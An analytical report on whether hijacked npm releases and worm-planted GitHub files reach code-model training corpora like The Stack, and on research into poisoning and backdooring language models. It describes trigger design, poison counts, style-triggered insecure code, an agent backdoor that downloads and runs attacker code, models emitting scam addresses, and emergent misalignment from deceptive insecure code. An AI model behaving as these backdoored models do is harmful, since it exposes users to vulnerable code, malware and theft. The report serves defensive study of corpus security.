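Maintainers usually remove a malicious commit soon after somebody notices it. We can estimate how much this protects a corpus by assuming that an archive visits a repository once in every 30-day period, at a random moment independent of the attacker's timing.

If the archive visits a repository every 30 days, it has about a 0.28% chance (2 hours out of 720) of copying a malicious commit that stays on the main branch for two hours. It is certain to copy one that stays for 60 days. If visits came at irregular intervals averaging 30 days, the chance of copying the 60-day commit would fall to about 86%. If the archive visited every day, the chance of copying the two-hour commit would rise to 8.3%.

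BigCode used only the archive's last visit to each repository before its cut-off date, so a clean copy from that visit would replace an earlier malicious one. A malicious commit could therefore enter the corpus only if it was on the main branch during that visit. For a two-hour attack at a random time in the year before the visit, the chance is 2 in 8,760, or about 0.023%. A hundred such attacks on different repositories would have about a 2% chance of leaving at least one malicious commit in the corpus. The same reasoning applies to The Stack v3, whose crawler downloaded each repository once.

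Code that exists only in the registry never enters by this path, however long it stays on npm.

### Installed packages committed into other projects

Copies in other people's projects can last much longer than the original. npm installs packages in a project's node_modules folder. Most developers keep this folder out of their repositories because npm can recreate it, but some commit it. A developer who installed axios 1.14.1 during its three hours on npm, then committed the folder and pushed it to GitHub, would have copied the malicious manifest there. The manifest might stay there for years if the project were abandoned.

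Committing installed packages to a repository was once a large source of code on GitHub. *DéjàVu* (2017), a study of duplicate files, found that only 6% of JavaScript projects included their node_modules folder, but these projects accounted for almost 70% of the files. The study analysed 4.5 million projects and 428 million files in several languages, according to *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024). These figures are nine years old, and the habit may be less common now.

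The generated-file check probably blocks most of this code. The Stack v2 used a classifier called go-enry, a port of the program GitHub uses to sort files by language, and that program treats anything inside a folder named node_modules as generated. But developers also copy libraries into folders with other names, such as "lib" or "static", which is known as vendoring. Neither version of the corpus lists a rule that removes vendored files. The Stack v3 labels them and lets users decide whether to remove them. *CodeGraph* (2026) cites the large amount of generated and vendored code on GitHub as its reason for building on a filtered subset of The Stack v2 instead of raw data.

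Vendored copies would then go through deduplication, which usually removes a lightly modified file and keeps the official one. The code most likely to survive is a separate, readable payload file in a vendored copy of a hijacked release. Such a copy would exist only if someone downloaded the release during the few hours it was available, committed it to a public repository and left it there.

### Whether corpora keep files that somebody has since repaired

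Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) showed in *Cracks in The Stack* that old code with ordinary bugs persists in this way. They matched the identifiers of all the files in The Stack v2 (582.9 million in the full version and 87.2 million in the smallest deduplicated one) against World of Code, a research collection of the histories of nearly all public open-source projects. In a random sample of 1 in 128, they checked whether any project had later changed each file, and whether the programmer's note on the change contained words such as "fix" or "bug".

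In the full version of the corpus, 17.3% of files had a newer version somewhere, and 17.3% of those had also received an apparent bug fix, or about 3% of the corpus. In the deduplicated version, the figures were 10.2% and 14.4%, or about 1.5% of the corpus. The researchers then searched the whole deduplicated version for fixes that mention a CVE, the standard public identifier for a known security flaw. They found such fixes for 19,944 files, covering 6,947 different CVEs.

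Half of the updates dated from June 2020 or earlier, more than three years before BigCode's snapshot. Although BigCode took the latest commit from every repository, the snapshot could still include faulty versions of these files, because one project may have fixed a file while others that had copied it earlier kept the faulty version.

A file from a hijacked release could persist for the same reason, but probably much less often. A vulnerable version of a library may be the current one for months or years, long enough for thousands of projects to copy it, while a hijacked release is usually available for only a few hours. The study is also limited by its reliance on keywords. When the researchers checked 20 of the supposed fixes by hand, three were not clearly fixes. The search would also have missed any security fix whose note gave no CVE number.

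Jahanshahi and Mockus also found that 15.5% of files in the full version appeared in more than one project. Two-thirds of these were listed in the corpus under a different project from the one where they first appeared. Searching for hijacked code by the affected library's name would therefore miss many copies.

### Documentation, articles and archives

Some text in The Stack v2 came from package registries. BigCode collected documentation for popular libraries on thirteen package platforms, including npm and PyPI, from each library's homepage or its README, the introductory file that a registry displays on the package's page. BigCode did not scan this documentation for malware, but a hijacker puts the payload in the program files and has no need to alter the README. The documentation also made up only 1.6 billion of the 913 billion tokens in the largest StarCoder2 training set.

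Articles about attacks are probably the most likely way for code from a hijacked release to reach a model. Security companies' analyses often include excerpts from the payload, and these pages stay online long after npm has removed the release. BigCode added programming blogs and tutorials from existing web crawls to its documentation set, again without a malware scan. Developers of general language models use far more web text than that. *daVinci-LLM*, for example, took most of its general text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An excerpt is usually short, and the surrounding text explains that the code is malicious, so a model trained on it learns about the attack and is less likely to learn the payload as a normal way to write a program.

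Malware collections are another possible source. When researchers publish samples of malicious packages on GitHub, they put registry code into a source repository, and nobody rushes to remove it. The crawler for The Stack v3 emptied or dropped binary files, so samples inside compressed or encrypted archives would not enter the corpus, but samples stored as plain text could.

An archive can also collect from the registries themselves, as Software Heritage does with npm and PyPI. BigCode could have included these copies in its source code, but it selected only GitHub repositories from the archive. A developer who included registry copies would face another timing problem. Malicious axios 1.14.1 was on npm for 174 minutes, so an archive that visited once every 30 days would have had a 0.4% chance of copying it. An archive that copied every new release as it appeared would have caught nearly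 all hijacked releases and kept them after npm deleted its own copies.

### What worms leave on GitHub

A worm that steals a GitHub token can write to every repository the token's owner controls and create new ones. The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 created public repositories under its victims' accounts and put their stolen credentials in them. The attacker behind the keyv outbreak also left malicious commits in official repositories.

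These files are already on GitHub, so they don't need to be copied there from the registry. A crawl like that of The Stack v3 could find them easily. Hugging Face compiled its list of repositories partly from GH Archive, which records public activity on GitHub and would normally include a new public repository. The five-star rule applies only to forks, and a repository doesn't need a licence. The crawler would download the repository if it still existed at the time of the crawl.

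The filters would then treat each kind of file differently. A file that held stolen credentials as a long encoded string would fail the encoded-data check. If the credentials were in plain text, the program StarPII would try to replace keys, passwords and email addresses with placeholders. A short script that steals credentials, or a short configuration file that tells GitHub to run one, could pass all the filters. Deduplication would reduce hundreds of identical copies to one.

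How long such files stay up depends on how quickly GitHub and the victims find them. The maintainers of a busy project will probably notice a strange commit within hours, but the owner of an account with a few forgotten student projects may not notice for months. A crawler will almost certainly visit in that time.

### Has anyone searched for hijacked releases?

In the studies closest to this question, BigCode scanned for malware in general, Jahanshahi and Mockus looked for repaired bugs and licence problems, and Rokon and colleagues searched GitHub for malware repositories. None of them checked a training corpus for known hijacked releases, so they provide no measured rate to compare with the estimates above.

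Such a search would be feasible. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) already uses The Stack v2 to estimate whether models had seen the faulty or corrected version of code in 16,899 pairs from Java projects. A similar study could compare files from hijacked releases with the genuine files they replaced.

The unfiltered corpus described in Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* would make it easier to search for a known malicious file. It gives every stored file an SHA-1 hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and lists all the repositories that contain the file. A researcher with a sample could compute its hash and look it up. Exact matching would miss edited copies, but the corpus also keeps near-duplicates and labels the groups they belong to. The search could cover only attacks from before August 2025. It would also miss some files because 28.3 billion of the corpus's 43.9 billion file entries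 have no stored content, mostly because the file was binary, too large, or in a language the software could not identify.

Nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data of most commercial models. Lozhkov and colleagues noted in early 2024 that OpenAI and Google did not disclose how they developed GPT-4 and Gemini, and that the developers of Code Llama, Mistral and DeepSeekCoder had released their models but not the training data. In 2026, Hugging Face still said that the developers of most code models never release their training data. Without that data, outsiders cannot tell whether a company copies package registries as well as GitHub, when it took its snapshots, whether it removes vendored libraries, or whether it scans for malware.

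## What does it take for planted code to change a model?

A single malicious file in a training corpus probably has no noticeable effect on the model. Researchers trying to implant backdoors have used from 20 to about half a million samples, with all the samples in each attack written to teach the same association. The number an attacker needs depends on what the model has to learn and on how much clean training comes afterwards.

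### How an attacker builds a poisoned set

The attacker chooses a trigger and a target behaviour, then writes samples in which the target follows the trigger. In the string-reversing example earlier, the trigger was a line of code that never runs and the target was a false description of the function. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of writing a trigger. The attacker can use the same line in every sample, fill in a template with a few random parts, or have a language model write a new comment that suits the surrounding code. The third kind is the hardest to notice. Triggers made of rare tokens worked more often than those made of common ones and were set off by accident less often, presumably because there are few clean samples with those tokens that could teach the model something else about them.

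The samples must also differ from one another. Deduplication would remove identical copies, and a model that has seen only one wording may not apply the rule in new situations. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used a language model to write their poisoned samples. They gave it 20 technical fields, 500 topics in each field and up to 50 document styles, such as a changelog or a forum answer. This allows up to 500,000 combinations, all with the same trigger and target.

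The result also depends on training settings, which the attacker doesn't control. Training software usually averages over a batch of samples before it adjusts the model. When Wang and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of the training samples for the model CodeT5, a fixed trigger worked more than 30% of the time with one sample per batch, and never with larger batches. A lone poisoned sample probably has little influence when the software averages it with many clean ones.

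Twenty poisoned samples in a training set of 300,000 could make the attack succeed more than 80% of the time. The conditions favoured the attacker because the poison was in the fine-tuning data for one narrow task, describing what a function does, and the target output was a fixed sentence.

### Getting the samples collected

An attacker who can't edit a corpus directly must put poisoned samples where its builders will find them. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker can propose changes to a popular repository and hope that a maintainer accepts them, or publish new repositories and make them look popular. The attacker could also publish a poisoned copy of a whole dataset, which would give exact control over the amount of poison, but model developers mostly use datasets from well-known institutions. The researchers consider the repository methods laborious and uncertain, and expect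 them to poison only a very small share of a corpus.

GitHub stars, which signal a repository's popularity, can be bought. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, searched GitHub's activity records for accounts that did almost nothing except star a repository, and for groups of accounts that starred the same repositories at about the same time. They found that fake starring had grown rapidly in 2024. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived malware repositories disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. The buyers were trying to attract human victims, and the study does not show that anyone bought stars to get a repository into a training corpus.

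Buying stars would help an attacker get code into some datasets more than others. CodeSearchNet, the dataset that Wang and colleagues used, consists of code from popular repositories, so an attacker's repository would need some popularity to be included. The Stack v3 requires stars only for forks, so an attacker could avoid the requirement by starting a new repository. Among near-duplicate files, The Stack v2 kept the one from the most popular repository, so an attacker who bought enough stars could get a poisoned copy of someone else's file into the dataset in place of the original. This would be much cheaper for an obscure library than for a popular one like axios.

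### Early attacks on code completion

The first of these attacks targeted code-completion models, which suggest the next line of code. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster and colleagues (2021) poisoned two such models so that they recommended a weak form of encryption. This encryption turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, so patterns in the original remain visible. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes the backdoor as easy to notice because it activated whenever a program used an encryption library.

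A person or a scanner could also find the insecure code in the poisoned files, but later attacks made this harder. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani et al., 2024) moved the poison into comments and documentation, which many code scanners ignore, and left out the most suspicious parts of the code the attacker wanted the model to produce. The model learned to fill in the missing parts. *CodeBreaker* (Yan et al., 2024) used a language model to rewrite insecure code so that it kept its flaw but no longer matched what scanners look for.

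An attacker who has planted a backdoor in a code-completion model still has to get the trigger into the model's input. That input is mostly code the programmer has already written, which is unlikely to contain an odd phrase chosen by a stranger.

### A coding style as the trigger

Tran and colleagues solved this problem by using the layout of the code as the trigger. Many programmers run a formatter, a program that rearranges spaces and line breaks according to fixed rules without changing what the code does. Of the top 100 Python repositories on GitHub, after exclusions, 68% require contributors to follow a particular style. The researchers tried five formatters and mostly used Yapf, because its style was the most distinctive. Anyone who formats code with Yapf supplies the trigger without knowing it.

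In this attack, the attacker fine-tunes an open model rather than poisoning a public corpus, then publishes the model as a secure coding assistant and waits for programmers to install it. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

The attacker needs two rounds of fine-tuning. In the first, the model learns to distinguish the five styles by training on more than 100,000 real Python scripts, each formatted in one of them. In the second, it learns to write flawed code after code in the trigger style and secure code otherwise. The second round used between 13,638 and 32,706 samples, depending on the flaw, half of them poisoned and half benign. The researchers had another copy of the model write the scripts for this round and used the code scanner CodeQL to sort them into vulnerable and secure.

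They trained a separate model for each of five common kinds of flaw. The table gives the results for two of them: improper input validation, where a program fails to check the data it receives, and SQL injection, where a user's input can alter a command to a database.

| Flaw and test set | Flawed code with the trigger style | Flawed code without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation, generated scripts | 94.9% | 3.2% |
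| Input validation, real scripts doing relevant tasks | 90.9% | 5.8% |
| Input validation, random real scripts | 46.8% | 1.4% |
| SQL injection, generated scripts | 67.2% | 25.3% |
| SQL injection, real scripts doing relevant tasks | 35.3% | 1.1% |
| SQL injection, random real scripts | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The rates are lower for random scripts, presumably because the flaw didn't fit in many of the functions the model had to complete. A function that doesn't use a database, for example, can't contain a SQL injection flaw. For comparison, the researchers trained a model on the same input-validation flaw with a fixed phrase as the trigger. It did nearly as well on the relevant real scripts, at 90.5%, but reached only 7.2% on the random ones.

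The experiment also used CodeQL to test whether the finished model's output was vulnerable. It therefore measures how often the model wrote code that this scanner flags, which is not quite the same as code an attacker could exploit. A programmer who ran CodeQL on the suggestions would also have caught the ones counted as successes.

The poisoned models were somewhat worse at ordinary programming. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the original model solved 85.4%, the model poisoned for input validation 80.0% and the one poisoned for SQL injection 73.8%. On MBPP, a similar test, the input-validation model fell from 90.5% to 83.6%. Both drops for the input-validation model are larger than the abstract's figure of less than 5%. A careful user might notice the difference by comparing a poisoned model with the original, but the published model would probably have a new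 name and no obvious counterpart.

Further training on clean code did little to remove the backdoor. After the researchers fine-tuned a smaller poisoned model on 8,000 secure scripts, its rate for input validation was almost unchanged, at 97.8%, while its rate for SQL injection fell from 72.4% to 60.2%. Telling the model in the prompt to avoid the flaw also had almost no effect.

Someone who can only leave files on GitHub could not carry out this attack, because it requires thousands of matched pairs, a fixed order of training and an attacker who develops the model. To find out what planted files alone can do, researchers have to poison pretraining data, where the samples are scattered among billions of ordinary words.

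### 250 documents and a model that produces gibberish

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data. At 0.1%, a common figure in earlier work, an attacker would need 260 million tokens of poison for a model trained on 260 billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained some models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger ones were trained on far more clean data. They also trained some models of the two smallest sizes on half that amount and others on double.

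Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data at random positions and repeated each combination three times.

They judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

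The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. The same number made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data, a share more than 20 times as large, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors become visible only after fine-tuning has taught the model to answer questions. Measuring it early made the large experiment feasible, but the result describes a model without the further training that a commercial developer would add.

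A smaller experiment suggests that further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took a partly pretrained model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. When they then trained the model on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned samples, but they tested only three mixtures, too few to find a rule.

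### 250 documents and a model that runs a command

Hu and colleagues tried to implant a more dangerous behaviour and checked whether it survived later training. The model would issue a command that downloads a program from the attacker's address and runs it at once. The attacker could change that program at any time. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on web pages, then turned each into an agent, a model whose output a computer carries out as commands. This took three more stages of training on clean data, which used examples of good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice tasks that a program could check.

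The researchers compared two kinds of poison. One was sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. The other was ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software change, that stated the connection between trigger and command as fact. They also compared two triggers, a string of rare characters and any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. An attacker would have to plant the rare string where the agent would read it, but the company's own computers might already have such a path.

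In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of the training data, or roughly half a million documents. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model after all its training. The model attempted each prompt 32 times.

| Trigger | Kind of poison | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | Statements | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | Statements | 10.5% | 1.8% |
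| File path | Sample conversations | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | Sample conversations | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Poison written as ordinary prose worked much better than poison written as imitation conversations, even though the conversations were closer to how the model would eventually be used. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning replaces a pattern of reply the model has learned, but not what it has learned as fact. If so, a filter for suspicious conversations would miss the more effective kind of poison.

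Larger models were more vulnerable. With the path trigger and written statements, the share of prompts with a success rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The three runs at 1.7 billion ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so the exact figures depend a good deal on chance.

The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret because the test prompts also differed. Prompts with the file path asked the agent to set something up, and one mentioned a remote setup script, so downloading and running a program would be a natural response. For the rare string, the researchers used unrelated tasks and excluded requests to download or install anything. Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the kind of request. The poisoned models almost never produced the command on ordinary tasks without a trigger, but the reported controls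 did not include setup requests that mentioned other paths.

The attack became much weaker with fewer documents. In single runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, it succeeded at least once on 20.0% of prompts at the full dose, 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase from 0.8% to 1.4% to chance.

With 250 documents, the command never appeared after the later training in any of five runs. These runs covered both triggers at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but only the path trigger at 4 billion. In each run, about 1,000 prompts were tried 32 times each, for a total of around 32,000 attempts. With the path trigger, even 2,500 documents had no effect on the two smaller models once the later training was finished.

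### Why the target behaviour matters

The two studies used the same number of documents and got opposite results, but they don't contradict each other.

| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes tested with 250 documents | 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters |
| Target behaviour | Any gibberish | One exact command |
| Time of measurement | During pretraining | After three further stages of training |
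| Result with 250 documents | Success at every size | No successes |

Any nonsense will do when a model only has to produce gibberish. The other attack requires it to reproduce a particular address exactly, within a working command, in a format that never appeared in the poisoned data. The model must also do this instead of giving the useful answer that its later training rewarded. It therefore has far more to learn than it does for gibberish, and more opportunity to lose what it learned.

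It is unclear which of these stopped the 250-document attack. The results for those runs begin after the first round of fine-tuning, so the models may have learned the command and lost it, or never learned it. The German-switching backdoor weakened gradually, so it is plausible that they learned it first.

The number of documents may also not be the only factor for a harder target. With the rare string, an attack using 50,000 documents succeeded on 20.8% of prompts for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but on only 0.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The poison's share of the corpus may have mattered, since it was 0.025% of the smaller corpus and 0.01% of the larger one. But each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could also be due to chance.

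Making a model write insecure code is harder than the task in either study, because the flaw has to fit into a different program each time, with the right variable names and without breaking anything. Hu and colleagues call this case particularly concerning but did not test it. In the experiments that did produce flawed code, such as those by Tran and colleagues, the attacker controlled fine-tuning. So the 250-document result does not show that a few hundred files on GitHub could make a commercial model write vulnerable code.

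In both pretraining studies, the researchers also placed the poison directly in the training data. A real attacker would have to publish more than 250 documents for 250 to be crawled and survive filtering and deduplication. But anyone with a language model could easily write 250 varied documents, and an attacker could publish many times that number.

### Scam addresses in code from deployed models

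In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a program to buy tokens on Pump.fun, a trading site for the cryptocurrency Solana. The program ChatGPT eventually wrote sent the user's private key, the secret that controls a wallet, to a fraudulent interface called SolanaAPIs. Within 30 minutes of running the program, the user had lost everything in the wallet, about $2,500.

*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pump.fun had no official interface for trading by program. The scammers published documentation for their own interface on GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium, where it faced no competition from genuine documentation. Its wording closely matched what a programmer would ask for. An ordinary request led to the harmful answer, so the scammers needed no hidden trigger.

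To find out how common this is, Chen and colleagues built an automated test. They started with about 307,000 addresses from two public lists of scam sites and found 28,570 pages that were still readable. For each page, a language model wrote programming requests that the page might help to answer, 265,114 in total. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-V3) then wrote code for these requests, and three security services checked every web address in the code. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained an address that at least one service flagged as malicious.

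A model wrote each prompt from a scam page, with instructions to make the request specific enough to lead to that page. The resulting rate therefore doesn't measure how often programmers receive dangerous code, and somebody who asks for help sorting a list runs no comparable risk.

The researchers then selected prompts that had led all four models to produce a malicious address. Three people checked that the requests looked like normal programming work, which left 1,377 prompts. The researchers gave these to seven models released in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced malicious addresses least often, in response to 12.9% of the prompts, followed by GPT-5 at 22.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 34.3%. DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 produced them most often, at 47.3%. Gemini's figure was low largely because it refused 40% of the requests. Of the programs it completed, 22.3% contained a malicious address, close to GPT-5's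 24.7%.

These percentages are high because the prompts had already led four models to give malicious addresses. GPT-4o did so for every one of these prompts in the original test, but in 50.0% of cases when the researchers retested it in November 2025. They suggest that OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime.

### Did the addresses come from training data?

Chen and colleagues conclude that scam sites have contaminated training data on a large scale. Contamination is a reasonable explanation for some of the results, but they did not inspect any training data. A model can also produce a malicious address by copying or guessing it from the prompt.

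Of the 3,150 prompts that drew malicious addresses from all four models, 1,991 named a known scam address or domain. A model can repeat an address in the prompt without having memorized the scam. The researchers limited the number of such prompts in the final set, where they make up 342 of 1,377.

The researchers' own example shows that the remaining prompts can have the same problem. The prompt-writing model was given a scam page at one address and wrote a request for a script that uses "the YoMix.IO API" to mix Bitcoin. All four models wrote code that connected to yomix.io, which the security services flagged. The researchers kept the prompt because yomix.io differs from the domain on the original list. But yomix.io is in the prompt, and any model that knows how programmers usually name such interfaces could have added the rest of the address.

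The overlap between models is also ambiguous. All four produced the same 2,029 malicious domains, and Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that different companies' crawlers had collected the same scam sites. But the models had also answered the same prompts. They had only 1,119 full addresses in common. We would expect this if each model took a name from the prompt and made up the rest of the address, though a model that remembered only the domain would behave the same way.

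The best evidence for memory comes from the 1,035 prompts in the final set that named no known scam address. The seven newer models responded to these with 1,853 different malicious domains, 748 of which were on the original lists. Guesswork is a less convincing explanation for so many matches. But Chen and colleagues don't report how many of these prompts named the service, and a model could often work out the domain from that name.

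The dates also cast doubt on whether the Solana case involved poisoned training data. Pump.fun opened in January 2024, and Chen and colleagues give October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data. If ChatGPT was using that version, it could not have learned about a Pump.fun interface in pretraining, and the address must have come from a later update or a web search. The scammers' documentation would still have caused the loss, but not by poisoning a training corpus.

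Researchers could test the two explanations with scam sites that first appeared after a model's training data ended. If the model produced these addresses as often as older ones, memory could not be the main cause. They could also remove every service name from the prompts, or take a model trained on an open corpus and search that corpus for the addresses the model produces.

### Insecure code without a trigger

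Insecure code can also affect a model's behaviour outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, such as the claim that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers.

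The code alone did not cause the change. In a control experiment, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but to users who had requested it for a computer security lesson. A model trained on these examples did not become hostile. The researchers interpret this to mean that the hostile model had learned from the apparent intention to deceive someone who had asked for help. They also trained a version to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and its hostile answers also depended on the trigger.

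Other groups have reproduced the effect, mostly with other material. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore normal behaviour.

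In the original experiment, the entire fine-tuning set was insecure code, but insecure code makes up far less of a general code corpus. Files whose catalogued security flaws were later fixed made up about 0.02% of the deduplicated Stack v2, and even if there were really a hundred times as many insecure files, their share would be only about 2%. Code in a repository also usually lacks the request and the deceptive reply that seem to have mattered in the experiment, and the model's developer would normally train it on many thousands of examples of good answers after pretraining.

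## How does a hijacked release differ from code planted to poison a model?

The same file would have the same effect on a model whether a hijacker or a poisoner published it, because the model learns only from the text. Their intentions matter only because they lead to different files. A hijacker needs one program that runs on every machine that installs it, and has little reason to rewrite it. A poisoner needs many different texts that teach the same association, and the code in them never has to run.

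| | Hijacked release | Planted poison |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Computers that install or load the package | A model trained on the text |
| Location | Usually only the package registry | Repositories, documentation sites and other places that corpus builders copy |
| Number and variety of samples | Up to hundreds of releases, often with one payload | Tens to thousands of samples, worded differently around the same trigger or claim |
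| Time in public | Usually minutes or hours | Weeks or longer, until a crawler visits |
| Form of the code | Often compressed, encoded or scrambled | Readable, and similar to the text around it |
| Public warnings | Advisories that name the package, often on the same day | Usually none |

These are typical cases, and some attacks cross the lines. The keyv attacker, for instance, committed malware to the source repository before publishing it.

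The last row matters a good deal to anyone who cleans a corpus. OSV's *MAL-2026-3990* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, identifies malicious code in one charting package and carries the date of the attack. A corpus builder can search for a package named in such an advisory. Planted poison harms no computer, so nobody has the same reason to report it. Statistical screening may not find it either. When Wang and colleagues hid 20 poisoned samples among 454,451, a common defence failed to remove any of them.

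### The AntV releases of 19 May 2026

The charting package in that advisory belongs to AntV, a group of data-visualisation libraries that began at the Chinese company Alibaba. On 19 May 2026 an attacker used the npm account atool to publish 637 malicious releases of 317 packages, according to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*, though the same article also gives the number of packages as 314. Snyk's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits AntV* (2026) counts 323 packages, and Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits @antv Ecosystem, 639 Compromised npm Package Versions* (2026) counts 639 releases.

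SafeDep and Snyk report that the uploads came in two automated waves between 01:39 and 02:06 UTC, with two malicious releases for most packages. Socket reports later times, but it detected the releases a median of only about 6.7 minutes after publication.

A model's training depends on how many different texts get through the filters, so the 637 malicious releases can't be compared directly with the 250 poisoned documents that could make a model produce gibberish in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. The Stack v1, v2 and v3 are all older than the attack, so the estimate below is inferred from The Stack v2's published rules and is not a measurement of what any corpus contains.

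Every release carried the same payload in a file called index.js. SafeDep describes it as a single line of 498 KB, and Microsoft (2026) also found a single line, containing 1,732 encoded strings. If a crawler had collected all 637 copies, deduplication would have left one. Lozhkov and colleagues' filter would then have removed that copy, because they discarded JavaScript files with any line over 1,000 characters, and this line is about 500 times that limit.

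The check for encoded data, which applies to any encoded string over 1,024 characters, might also have removed the file. The file averages fewer than 300 characters for each of its 1,732 strings, so most of them must be under the limit. But the payload also contained several complete encrypted files, including a script of about 150 lines that would probably exceed it.

SafeDep also found three commits containing the same malware scrambled in a new way, which the attacker had apparently made through a fork of AntV's G2 repository. Scrambling changes most of the names in a program, so deduplication might have kept all three, leaving four payloads instead of one. But BigCode would not have collected these commits, because it took only the latest commit on each repository's main branch and they belonged to no branch. The line limit would also have removed them, as it would have removed 637 differently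 scrambled payloads.

The manifests are harder to dismiss as possible poison. Each malicious release had an added instruction to run index.js, and 630 of them also listed a dependency stored in one of the three commits. JSON files are exempt from the 1,000-character limit. The manifests varied because they came from more than 300 packages, but 626 releases contained the same 40-character commit identifier.

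A corpus built from GitHub would not have included these manifests, because the attacker published them only on npm. A corpus built from npm might keep one manifest for each package, either clean or malicious depending on its rule for choosing among near-duplicates. In the worst case, the corpus would contain over 300 different documents with the same dangerous line. If a model repeated the line in a new manifest, npm would fetch the malware as long as GitHub still had the commit.

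This outcome is unlikely. When Hu and colleagues tried to teach models one exact command, 250 documents had no effect that survived later training. The outcome would also require an archive to have copied the releases before GitHub, which runs npm, removed them.

The worm also left files on GitHub. With a stolen token, it could add five files to a victim's repository: the payload, two short settings files and two copies of a readable start-up script. The settings files and the script might pass the filters if they were on the main branch. But they were the same in every repository, so deduplication would leave about three documents in total.

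Microsoft also counted more than 2,200 public repositories the worm had created under victims' accounts to hold stolen data. Snyk reports that the data was encrypted, and long encrypted strings would fail the encoded-data check. Each repository's name combined two words from the *Dune* novels with a number, and the README files repeated the slogan "Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again" spelled backwards. This slogan is the only text from the attack known to have appeared in more than 250 places on GitHub. A model trained on all of them might learn to complete it.

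The AntV attack produced hundreds of copies of one program, and The Stack v2's rules would have removed them all. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted were far more varied and shared only the trigger and the switch to nonsense.

### Attacks that fit neither description

Whether someone has the right to publish a package doesn't determine what its code is for. An attacker with that right may still use the package to attack computers, as happened with xz in 2024.

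xz is a compression library found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes for about two years and became a trusted co-maintainer. In February 2024 this person published a release with a backdoor, in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer. On some servers, it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about five weeks later while investigating why logins had become slow, and he reported it to the oss-security mailing list.

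A corpus built from GitHub would have collected very little of this attack, although the attacker had the patience that planting poison would require and five weeks is long enough for a monthly crawl to copy the repository. The malicious program was hidden in compressed files that looked like test data, and code corpora normally leave out binary files. The script that started unpacking them was in the release archive but not in the source repository.

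In March 2022, the maintainer of node-ipc sabotaged the package by adding code that looked up a computer's approximate location and, if it appeared to be in Russia or Belarus, replaced the contents of files with a heart symbol. He put the code in the source repository as well as on npm, so a crawler could have copied it. But a model would probably have learned nothing noticeable from one small piece of code in one project.

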